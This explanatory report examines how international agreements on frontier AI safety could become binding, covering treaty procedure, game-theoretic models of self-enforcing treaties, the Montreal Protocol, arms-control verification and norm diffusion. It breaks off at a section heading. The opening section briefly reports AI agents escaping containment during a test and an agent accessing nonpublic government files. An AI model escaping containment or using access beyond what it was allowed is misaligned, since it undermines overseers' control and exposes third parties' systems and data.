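# When International Agreements on Frontier AI Safety Can Become Binding Global Standards

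## What makes an international standard binding

An international standard is a stated rule or level of performance for judging conduct in many countries, whether or not the law requires compliance. Such standards cover the length of a patent, the chemicals an army may keep, the accounting of uranium and the width of a freight container. Almost every state follows some of these standards, but others are not put into practice. Since 2023, governments have argued over whether the most advanced artificial intelligence also needs international safety standards, and whether those should be legally binding.

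Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse data and answer questions in many fields, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job. Developers train such a model with software that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a very large body of text and other data. Training at the frontier takes so much computing power that only a few companies can afford it, most of them in the United States and China. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Developers also turn models into AI agents by connecting them to tools such as a web browser and letting them carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments discuss dangers ranging from help with cyberattacks and weapons to systems that people can no longer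 control.

One country's rules cannot contain dangers of this kind, as two incidents in 2026 illustrate. In July, during a test, agents of the American company OpenAI escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though a government review later found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, both incidents happened before the systems had reached any customer. An Australian law on AI products sold in Australia would therefore have given no protection. When a company builds a system in one country, hosts it in another and offers it worldwide, different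 rules also apply to the same system. And once a model's weights leave the developer's control, nobody can recall them, so a country with strict rules gains little if its residents can download an equally powerful model from a country with lax rules.

National rules bind companies within a government's reach. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users for 18 days. But neither the US nor the Chinese government can give such an order to a developer in the other's country. This limit explains the interest in a frontier AI safety regime, meaning the rules, institutions and checks by which states would jointly limit dangers from frontier AI.

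### How states make a treaty

States usually give a standard legal force by treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so conventions, protocols and covenants all qualify. An agreement's status depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. For example, the 1984 agreement between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, although they called it a Joint Declaration.

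Making a treaty takes several steps. Negotiators first adopt a text, at an international conference normally by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting. Governments then sign it. If the treaty calls for ratification, as major treaties generally do, signing expresses a willingness to continue but does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms. Until it ratifies, a signatory must only refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty's obligations. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must consent. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

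A treaty's duties begin when it enters into force. The treaty's text sets the condition for this, which for an agreement among many states is commonly a fixed number of ratifications. Negotiators can also require that certain kinds of state be among those that ratify. This keeps the treaty from taking effect without the countries it most needs, but it can also let those countries block it. Even after it enters into force, the treaty binds only the states that have consented to it.

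Bringing a treaty into force can be slow, even between friendly governments with few disputes. Germany and the United Kingdom signed the Kensington Treaty, on cooperation in defence, the economy and technologies including AI, in July 2025. Their leaders exchanged ratifications in Berlin about fifteen months later, on 8 October 2026, and the treaty entered into force the same day, as the news agency Report noted in *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026).

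A state may join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the effect of certain provisions for that state. Reservations bring in governments that would otherwise stay out, but leave the parties with unequal duties. Some treaties forbid them, and no reservation may contradict the treaty's object and purpose. Amending the text for everyone is harder because it requires the consent of all parties unless the treaty provides another procedure.

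This is a serious drawback for a subject that moves quickly. Negotiators of environmental agreements have often worked around it by agreeing first on a framework convention, which sets general objectives, and later on protocols with specific obligations. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, developed from a 1985 framework convention.

Many treaties also allow a party to withdraw, which formally ends its own obligations, usually after a notice period. Russia's withdrawal from the European convention for the prevention of torture took effect on 1 November 2026, 28 years after Russia joined.

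### Declarations, voluntary commitments and technical standards

Much of what governments announce at summits is not a treaty. They often choose the word "declaration" because they want to state aspirations without creating obligations, as they did in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. Provisions of such a text can still become binding over time. The United Nations Treaty Collection cites the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which originally had no legal force but has provisions that came to reflect customary international law, the rules that states follow consistently because they regard them as legally required. This process depends on how other states behave over many years, so a government that wants a rule in place soon can hardly rely on it.

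A voluntary commitment, whether made by a state or a company, is a promise that creates no legal duty under international law. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of leading American technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI, in which the companies promise to identify and correct safety problems. The accord does not require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines, as the Slovenian newspaper Delo pointed out in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

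Technical standards specify the design or performance of a product. Most are written by committees of experts, drawn largely from the firms that make or buy the product. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) attributes about 80 percent of international product standards to two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Compliance is optional until a law or regulation adopts the standard. Lawmakers often do this, partly because a World Trade Organization treaty obliges member states to use international standards, whenever possible, as the technical basis of regulations that affect market access.

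One regulator's specification can also become the global standard in practice, without any international body. This can happen when the regulator controls access to the most desirable market and producers prefer to build a single version of their product for the whole world.

### Binding in law and binding in effect

An international standard can be binding in law, in effect, or both. It is binding in law when it creates an obligation under international law, as a treaty does for the states that have ratified it, and binding in effect when it changes what states and firms do.

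Russia's last years in the Council of Europe's torture-prevention convention show that a legal obligation can be valid and still have no effect. The convention gives an independent committee a mandate to monitor places of detention, and Russia, as a party, was obliged to cooperate. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the committee received numerous reports of torture in Russia and in occupied Ukrainian territory. The Russian authorities refused to cooperate, and the committee's experts could not verify the reports, according to UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture*.

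ISO's dimensions for freight containers are voluntary, yet they spread through world trade because ships, trains and trucks could pass the same box along without unpacking it. A carrier that used boxes of its own size would have shut itself out of this system. Büthe and Mattli say the standard played a major role in lowering long-distance shipping costs.

The container is an easy case, though, because each carrier gained by matching the others. A safety rule often burdens the firm or state that follows it, and a voluntary standard then needs some pressure behind it. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, issues its standards against money laundering as recommendations, not as a treaty, and puts states with weak controls on a public "gray list". Monaco is working to get off that list, according to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol on the Confiscation*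 (2026). Its efforts suggest that exposure and the fear of financial consequences can move a government to act even when no treaty obliges it to.

### Three tests

How far an international standard binds depends on whether it creates a legal duty, whether the states that matter have joined, and whether conduct has changed. A standard can do well on one of these tests and fail another, as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is a different subject from frontier AI safety.

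The convention is written to create legal duties, but it had not entered into force by October 2026. That month, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so all three were still missing. The convention also gives parties some choice over how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all frontier AI. Norway declared it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures".

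Which states an agreement needs depends on its subject. For frontier AI, they are the states that host the leading developers and their computing power, above all the United States and China. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), hopes for any global approach to AI safety depend on cooperation between those two. An agreement can therefore have many members and still lack the ones that matter most. Delo, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. China does not appear among the signatories of the Council of Europe's convention. If it also stayed out of a frontier safety agreement, it would be a holdout, a state outside an agreement whose success depends on it. The United States would be one too if it signed but never ratified.

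Conduct is the hardest of the three to judge, because states tend to join treaties that require what they already do. Their compliance may therefore reflect a selection effect rather than the treaty's influence. The EU, for example, ratified the convention and declared that it would apply it to private actors by implementing its own AI Act. That regulation dates from June 2024, almost three months before the convention opened for signature, so European companies' compliance with it would not be evidence that the convention changed anything.

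As of December 2026, no treaty on frontier AI safety binds the leading AI powers. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to establish a multilateral framework by 2027 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

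### Six conditions that might make the difference

Six conditions could explain why some standards pass all three tests while others fail. Each may be necessary, merely helpful or irrelevant, and one may make up for the lack of another.

1. The leading powers gain, in the sense that the states most able to make or break the standard expect to do better with it than without it.
2. Holdouts lose, for instance through non-party measures, which are trade or access restrictions that a treaty's members apply to states outside it.
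3. A moral framing makes refusal shameful, because campaigners or governments have presented the issue so that one side's conduct appears wrong rather than merely costly.
4. Compliance can be checked, which requires verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement.
5. Breach has a cost, so that a party which breaks the rules can expect to lose trade, technology, security or reputation.
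6. The regulated thing can be defined, as drafters of AI rules often try to do with a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train a model, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies.

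## Theories of why states accept binding rules

No authority above states can force them to join a treaty or keep it, so economists and political scientists have tried to explain why a government would bind itself. Interest-based theories explain the decision in terms of what a state gains or loses in money, trade or security by joining, staying out or cheating. Norm-based theories explain it in terms of shared expectations about how states ought to behave, and how campaigners change those expectations. Most scholars accept that both matter but disagree about which persuades states that would rather stay out to join.

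### Coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a coordination game, each player wants to do what the others do, as when carriers choose a type of freight container. Firms or states may disagree over which standard to adopt, but once they have settled on one, nobody gains by leaving it, so it doesn't need policing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, even though all would do better if everyone cooperated than if no one did. Suppose that two states share a polluted lake. Each can do half of the cleaning at a cost of 1.5, and each half is worth 1 to each state. If both clean, each comes out 0.5 ahead. But a state that leaves the work to its neighbour comes out 1 ahead, and a state that cleans alone loses 0.5. So neither cleans, and both get nothing. Economists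 use the term "free riding" for benefiting from others' efforts without contributing.

The economist Scott Barrett (2016) argues that the international system is very good at coordination and very bad at enforcement. He criticises climate negotiators for treating their problem as a prisoner's dilemma and relying on voluntary contributions. He advises designing agreements so that states face a coordination game instead.

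### A treaty that has to enforce itself

No third party can enforce an international environmental treaty, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which agreements states would keep voluntarily. In models of this kind, an agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Members have only one weak way to discipline each other. They do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes as a carrot and a stick. Doing less hurts the remaining members as well as the country that left.

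A simplified version with ten equal states shows the extent of this discipline. Complying with the treaty's rules lowers a state's payoff by 3.5 but raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If all ten comply, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. A state that complied alone would get 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, so without a treaty no state complies.

Treaty members decide together whether to comply, and do so only when it raises their combined payoff. With *k* members, each member's compliance brings the membership a total benefit of *k* and costs 3.5. Three members would therefore not comply, but four would. Each of the four would get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, while each of the six outsiders would get 4 without complying.

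This coalition of four is stable. If a member left, the other three would stop complying, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 4 to 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. Larger coalitions are unstable. In a treaty of five, each member gets 1.5, but any one of them could get 4 by leaving, because the remaining four would still comply. In any coalition of five to ten, a member gains 2.5 by leaving. A treaty with fewer than four members changes nothing, because its members do not comply.

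The ten states together gain 26 out of a possible 65. With 100 states facing the same costs and benefits, the stable coalition would still have four members, and the treaty would achieve only 4 percent of the possible gain. Barrett's own models led him to be similarly pessimistic about resources shared by many countries. Larger coalitions can form when compliance costs more, but they then achieve less. At a cost of 8.5, complying would benefit states only if at least nine did so together, and the ten states would gain 13.5 in total.

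### Raising the price of staying out

Treaty members can change these payoffs with non-party measures, such as restrictions on trade with outsiders. Suppose each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.5. When *k* other states are in the treaty, an outsider gets *k* − 0.5*k*, and would get *k* + 1 − 3.5 by joining. Joining is better when *k* is greater than five. The table shows one state's payoff, depending on how many of the other nine are members.

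| Other states in the treaty | If it joins | If it stays out, no trade measures | If it stays out, with trade measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

Once six states have joined, each of the remaining four gains by joining too, and once all ten have joined, none wants to leave. But the coalition of four is still stable, because a fifth state's payoff would fall from 2 to 1.5 if it joined. The trade measures have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with a good outcome and a poor one, and to reach the good one, enough states have to join together to pass the tipping point. A clause that delays the treaty's entry into force until six states have ratified it helps, because early ratifiers lose nothing while they wait for the others.

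The penalty also has to be large enough. If the measures imposed a loss of only 0.2 per member on an outsider, it would not gain by joining until 13 other states had joined, and there are only nine others. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) likewise finds that tying trade to a global public good, a benefit no country can be excluded from, creates a coordination game at best. The example also ignores the losses that trade restrictions cause the members who impose them. If those losses are large, outsiders may not believe the threat.

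Now suppose one of the ten leads in the regulated activity and has more to give up, so compliance costs it 8. Even with all nine others in the treaty, the leader would get 10 − 8 = 2 by joining and 4.5 by staying out. It stays out, and the other nine keep the treaty without it. To bring it in, they would have to raise the penalty to nearly 0.8 per member or pay the leader more than 2.5. A payment just above 2.5 would leave them better off, because the leader's compliance is worth 9 to them.

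A real leader would probably be harder to pressure. It is likely to have a large market and technology that other states want, so trade restrictions would hurt it less and hurt the members more. If most of the danger comes from the leader's own activity, an agreement among the other nine is worth much less than the example suggests.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the standard example of a treaty that changed states' incentives. It began with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

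The protocol obliges its parties to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it. It could enter into force only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so by then a state outside it had lost access to most of the market. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* says the trade ban created a tipping point like the one in the example, and that the treaty also gave chemical companies certainty about the future.

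One of those companies was DuPont, an American firm and the world's largest producer of CFCs. It had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it endorsed international limits. By then it faced possible American rules that would bind it but not its foreign competitors. A treaty would bind them all and create a market for substitutes that DuPont was well placed to develop.

The costs and benefits of joining the Montreal Protocol were different for poorer countries. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out because they would have had to give up cheap refrigerants to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries for the added cost of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the funding influenced them more than the protocol's ban on trade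 with non-members had on its own.

How much the treaty's design contributed to its success is debatable. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* puts more weight on the nature of the problem. The public could easily understand the risk of skin cancer, scientists agreed on the cause, and industry had reasonable substitutes. For most countries the expected benefits exceeded the costs, and influential states had reason to act even alone. In terms of the ten-state example, those states had a compliance cost below 1, so they were never in a prisoner's dilemma. Montreal is therefore good evidence that penalties and payments can bring in other states once the leading states have decided to act, but it provides little evidence about whether they can bring in a reluctant leading state.

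Later proposals have borrowed the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's plan for a climate agreement whose members would give each other trade benefits denied to outsiders. But Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft*, counts the Montreal Protocol among a few environmental treaties that succeeded, and concludes that most have failed to change state behavior appreciably.

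### When the great powers agree

Unlike the ten-state example, which treats states as equals, *All Politics Is Global* (2007), by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, starts from the inequality between them. In economic regulation, Drezner defines the great powers as the governments with the largest home markets, which at the time meant the United States and the European Union. Foreign firms have to meet their rules to sell there. If the great powers agree on a standard, they can usually get other states to adopt it, or can write it in a small club and press the rest to accept it. If they disagree, rival standards appear when each can attract allies. When few other states side with either of them, governments may sign what Drezner calls sham standards, which nobody enforces.

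*Three Pathways to Global Standards* (Gadinis, 2015) describes how the United States and the United Kingdom used access to their financial markets in the 1980s to pressure France, Germany and Japan into joining the 1988 Basel Accord, which set how much capital banks must hold. Gadinis's own theory gives smaller adopters a larger role than Drezner does. Each state that adopts a standard makes it more attractive to the next, because firms and regulators gain from using the same rules as more of their partners.

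States that would all prefer some deal to none can still fail to reach one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* takes up the economist Thomas Schelling's point that each party wants the shared benefits of cooperation but also the best terms for itself. This bargaining over terms comes before any question of enforcement, and it is missing from a model in which the terms are fixed and states can only accept or reject them.

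A leader may also sign a treaty to constrain successors. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model politicians who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while they are in office. More countries sign in this model than in the traditional one, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. But the effect is strongest when little of the benefit crosses borders, whereas AI developers in one country can endanger all the others.

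### Shallow treaties and managed compliance

States keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time, and scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments that negotiate a treaty generally mean to keep it. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, and the time that social and economic change takes. They therefore favored managing compliance by having parties report on what they do, settle what the rules mean and help those that fall behind. Sanctions burden the states that impose them, and the Chayeses thought they were rarely worth the effort.

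George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that a treaty is shallow. They measured depth by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the ten-state example, if compliance cost 0.9 instead of 3.5, every state would comply even without a treaty, so a treaty would have full compliance but no effect. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger penalties.

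The Montreal Protocol gives some support to both views. Its fund fits the Chayeses' idea of management because it addressed a lack of means, while its trade ban is the kind of penalty that Downs and his colleagues thought a deep agreement needs. Russia's refusal to cooperate with the Council of Europe's torture experts, however, is hard to attribute to unclear wording or a shortage of officials, and help and clarification do little when a government breaks a rule on purpose.

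Penalties for breach solve only part of the problem. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* argues that countries need incentives to ratify with deep commitments, to stay in, and to comply. Severe penalties can drive members out of a treaty. Barrett, in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, adds that even a country that does not want to free ride may hold back until it has some assurance that others will act. Researchers have tried to settle the argument about depth by comparing large numbers of treaties, but selection effects make this difficult.

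### Inspections that reveal too much

A penalty for cheating works only if someone detects the cheating, which can be the hardest part of controlling weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on arming, about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016, when two rivals could in principle agree on the same balance of power at lower cost. The usual explanation is that each fears secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse because the information that proves compliance also helps the other side attack them or win an arms race.

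In their model, one state may arm and another watches it. In each period, an effort to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. The watching state detects an unfinished effort with probability τ. The arming state keeps a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value to the two states of avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the arming state would gain from a finished weapon, compared with being caught and punished. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight states give to the next period. The left side is the reward a cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is the temptation to cheat. If a state can arm quickly, or if the weapon would greatly change the balance of power, τ has to be higher for the deal to hold.

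This sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to meet it. If they are not, the arming state has to let inspectors in, and monitoring also has a maximum, beyond which the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. For example, if the watching state needs a 70 percent chance of detecting cheating, but inspections that give more than a 50 percent chance would endanger the arming state, no deal is possible.

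Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and a deal to verify this could have spared both sides the 2003 war. But the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in presidential palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

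Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count because they took years to build in open shipyards. They did not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites could count missile silos.

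The design of an inspection can also ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987 after settling on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of the other missiles.

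Coe and Vaynman write that better sensors and more open societies could also help, as could a third party that inspects and reports only whether a state has complied. The third party has to be trustworthy, and the infiltration of the Iraq inspections shows how a state can undermine that trust. They also expect physical objects with no civilian equivalent, such as warships, to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states may want to curb military competition but be unwilling to restrict valuable civilian uses.

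The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off arose in important places. It may not have caused most failures, though, since rivals may also have lacked any wish for a deal. Trachtenberg (2025) takes this view of the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn an order that the United States wants to preserve. In Coe and Vaynman's model, opposed aims do not rule out a deal, because each side can see cheating in time to respond. The 1972 agreement between two hostile superpowers supports their view, though it left most of the arms race untouched.

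### How norms spread

Norm-based theories try to explain where a state's aims come from, whereas all the theories above take those aims as given and explain what serves them. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes a norm's life cycle in three stages.

In the first stage, the norm emerges. People with strong convictions, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for the protection of wounded soldiers and medical staff, and helped found what became the Red Cross. Campaigners depend heavily on moral framing. Opponents of female genital mutilation gained little support while people called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies value male circumcision. They gained more after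 renaming it and presenting it as violence against women.

If enough states accept the norm, a second stage begins, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. Governments adopt the norm without much pressure at home, because other governments have. They want to look legitimate to their own citizens and to other states, to belong, and to think well of themselves. States that already follow the norm press others to adopt it through praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. In the third stage, people take the norm for granted; few governments today, for example, would debate whether women should vote.

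Finnemore and Sikkink find that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed then. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines moved much faster. About 60 states, also roughly a third, supported a ban in May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by the end of the year.

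Which states accept a norm also matters. A critical state is one whose refusal would defeat the norm's purpose. For land mines, the critical states included producers and users such as France and Britain, both of which came to support a ban in mid-1997. South Africa under Nelson Mandela was influential because of its moral standing. But not every critical state has to agree, and the ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

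Norms spread more easily when they are clear and specific, and when campaigners can connect them to an older rule. Finnemore and Sikkink also cite research by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, who found that campaigns succeed most often when they concern legal equality, or bodily harm to innocent people where the chain from cause to victim is short and visible. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful campaign against alcohol, run by many of the same people, did not. Richard Price disputes that the subject decides the outcome, citing the taboo on chemical weapons.

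Finnemore and Sikkink call the one-third figure tentative and admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens where it does. They also base it mainly on norms that spread, so it is unclear how many others stalled after reaching a third of states. A norm can also pass that threshold without changing the states that matter most. Russia and China, which have two of the largest stocks of land mines, never joined the ban either. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. For these governments the norm had not reached the third stage, where states no longer weigh whether to comply.

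Finnemore and Sikkink treat a state's explanation for breaking a norm as evidence that the norm exists, since otherwise the state would have nothing to excuse. The United States, for example, explained at length why it needed landmines in Korea.

Norms and incentives can also work together. As *Earth stewardship* points out, if each nation came to prefer doing its part as long as most others did theirs, the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. This change in values would have the same effect as trade measures in Barrett's account.

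### Prohibition regimes

Ethan Nadelmann's *Global Prohibition Regimes* (1990) combines the two kinds of explanation to explain how states came to outlaw activities such as piracy, the slave trade and drug trafficking almost everywhere. In his account, a regime typically begins with an activity that most people consider legitimate. Religious groups, reformers or governments then redefine it as evil and press all states to ban it and sign conventions against it. If they succeed, states criminalize the activity and police enforce the ban. In the most successful regimes, the activity largely disappears.

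Nadelmann calls the campaigners transnational moral entrepreneurs, but he thinks they need more than conviction to prevail. The regimes that spread also suited the economic or political interests of the most powerful states. British abolitionists, for example, had the support of the world's strongest navy once their government took up the cause.

Even with that kind of backing, a regime can fail if the activity is hard to suppress. Navies could find the ships and harbours that pirates needed, but drug production needs little equipment or skill, is easy to hide, and serves buyers who will not report it. So a ban on drugs can be almost universal in law and still have limited effect.

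### What the cases can test

Each theory says something different about who should join a treaty, when, and what should happen afterwards.

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enforcing treaties (Barrett) | Reluctant states join after members penalise outsiders or pay joiners. States with very high compliance costs stay out. | A state joins at high cost to itself with no penalty or payment in view. |
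| Great-power agreement (Drezner) | The standard takes hold when the largest markets agree, even if many smaller states object. | The standard changes conduct widely while a great power opposes it. |
| Shallow treaties (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom) | Treaties without strong penalties ask for little change. | Members make costly changes under a treaty with weak penalties. |
| Managed compliance (Chayes and Chayes) | Breaches decline after clarification, money or technical help. | States with clear duties and ample means break the rules until others punish them. |
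| Transparency and security (Coe and Vaynman) | States limit what others can count from outside, or what inspectors can check without learning much else. | States accept inspections that expose their main military secrets. |
| Norm life cycle (Finnemore and Sikkink) | After about a third of states adopt the norm, others follow without material gain or pressure at home. | Late joiners respond only to trade, money or force. |
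| Prohibition regimes (Nadelmann) | A moral campaign succeeds when it suits powerful states and the activity is hard to hide. | A campaign succeeds against the interests of the powerful, or suppresses something easy to hide. |

Several theories often predict the same result, so a treaty's success may be weak evidence for any one of them. For example, both Barrett's model and the norm life cycle have a tipping point, so late joiners could be responding to growing trade losses or to growing social pressure. The order of events can help distinguish these explanations. If a government resisted years of moral criticism and joined soon after members restricted trade or offered money, interests are the better explanation. If it joined before either happened, despite some disadvantage to itself, the norm is a more plausible explanation. The reasons the government gave at the time are weaker evidence,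 because a state that joins to keep its market access has an incentive to claim moral motives.

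## What statistical studies of treaties find

The order of events can suggest why one state joined one treaty, but to find out whether treaties usually change how states behave, researchers compare many states over many years. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to pool such comparisons across every field. It found consistent success only among treaties on trade and finance.

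### The pooled evidence

Hoffman's team worked on the review for ten years. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimate a treaty's effect in numbers, as Hoffman wrote for the website Democracy Without Borders. They left out treaties between only two countries. They then combined the results of multiple studies in a meta-analysis. Only 82 of the studies reported their results in enough detail to be included, Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier told the magazine Nautilus. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

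Even a careful study of a treaty's effect is observational, because researchers cannot assign some states to join and others to stay out.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, migration and child labour, so Hoffman and colleagues converted the results to Z-statistics to compare them. A Z-statistic is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate. An effect of 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5 gives a Z of 4, which is strong evidence that the treaty had an effect. An effect of 10 points with a standard error of 10 gives a Z of 1, which is weak evidence, even though the estimated effect is five times as large.

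On this scale, a small effect measured with plenty of data can rank above a large effect measured with little. Economists can study yearly trade between thousands of pairs of countries, but wars and nuclear weapons programmes are rare. Part of the gap between trade treaties and security treaties may therefore come from the amount of data available.

In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the review found no measurable effect in the intended direction. In a policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties may lack rigorous study, which is a weaker claim than the brief's title. The review covered 53 treaties across six fields, an average of fewer than nine per field, so it provides little evidence about security treaties in particular. Yet in *International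 treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues question the usefulness of more than 250,000 existing treaties. Many of those are agreements between two countries, which the review excluded.

A larger body of work supports the result for trade. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (2025) combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. On average, membership increased trade, but the estimates vary widely and some are negative. They depend partly on which countries researchers compare and whether they separate the WTO's effect from that of other trade agreements. A likely reason for the positive average is that members of a trade treaty can deny market access to a member that breaks the rules, whereas members of a climate treaty cannot exclude any country from the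 benefit of a stable climate.

The worst result in the review was for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, whose adoption was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. This would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline. Closer scrutiny could also have revealed more of the child labour that already existed. Nearly every state has ratified the convention, so researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with its parties.

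Studies using other methods have reached different results. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites work by the political scientist Beth Simmons, who found weak evidence that ratification raised measles vaccination rates but no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

### Enforcement, forum and timing

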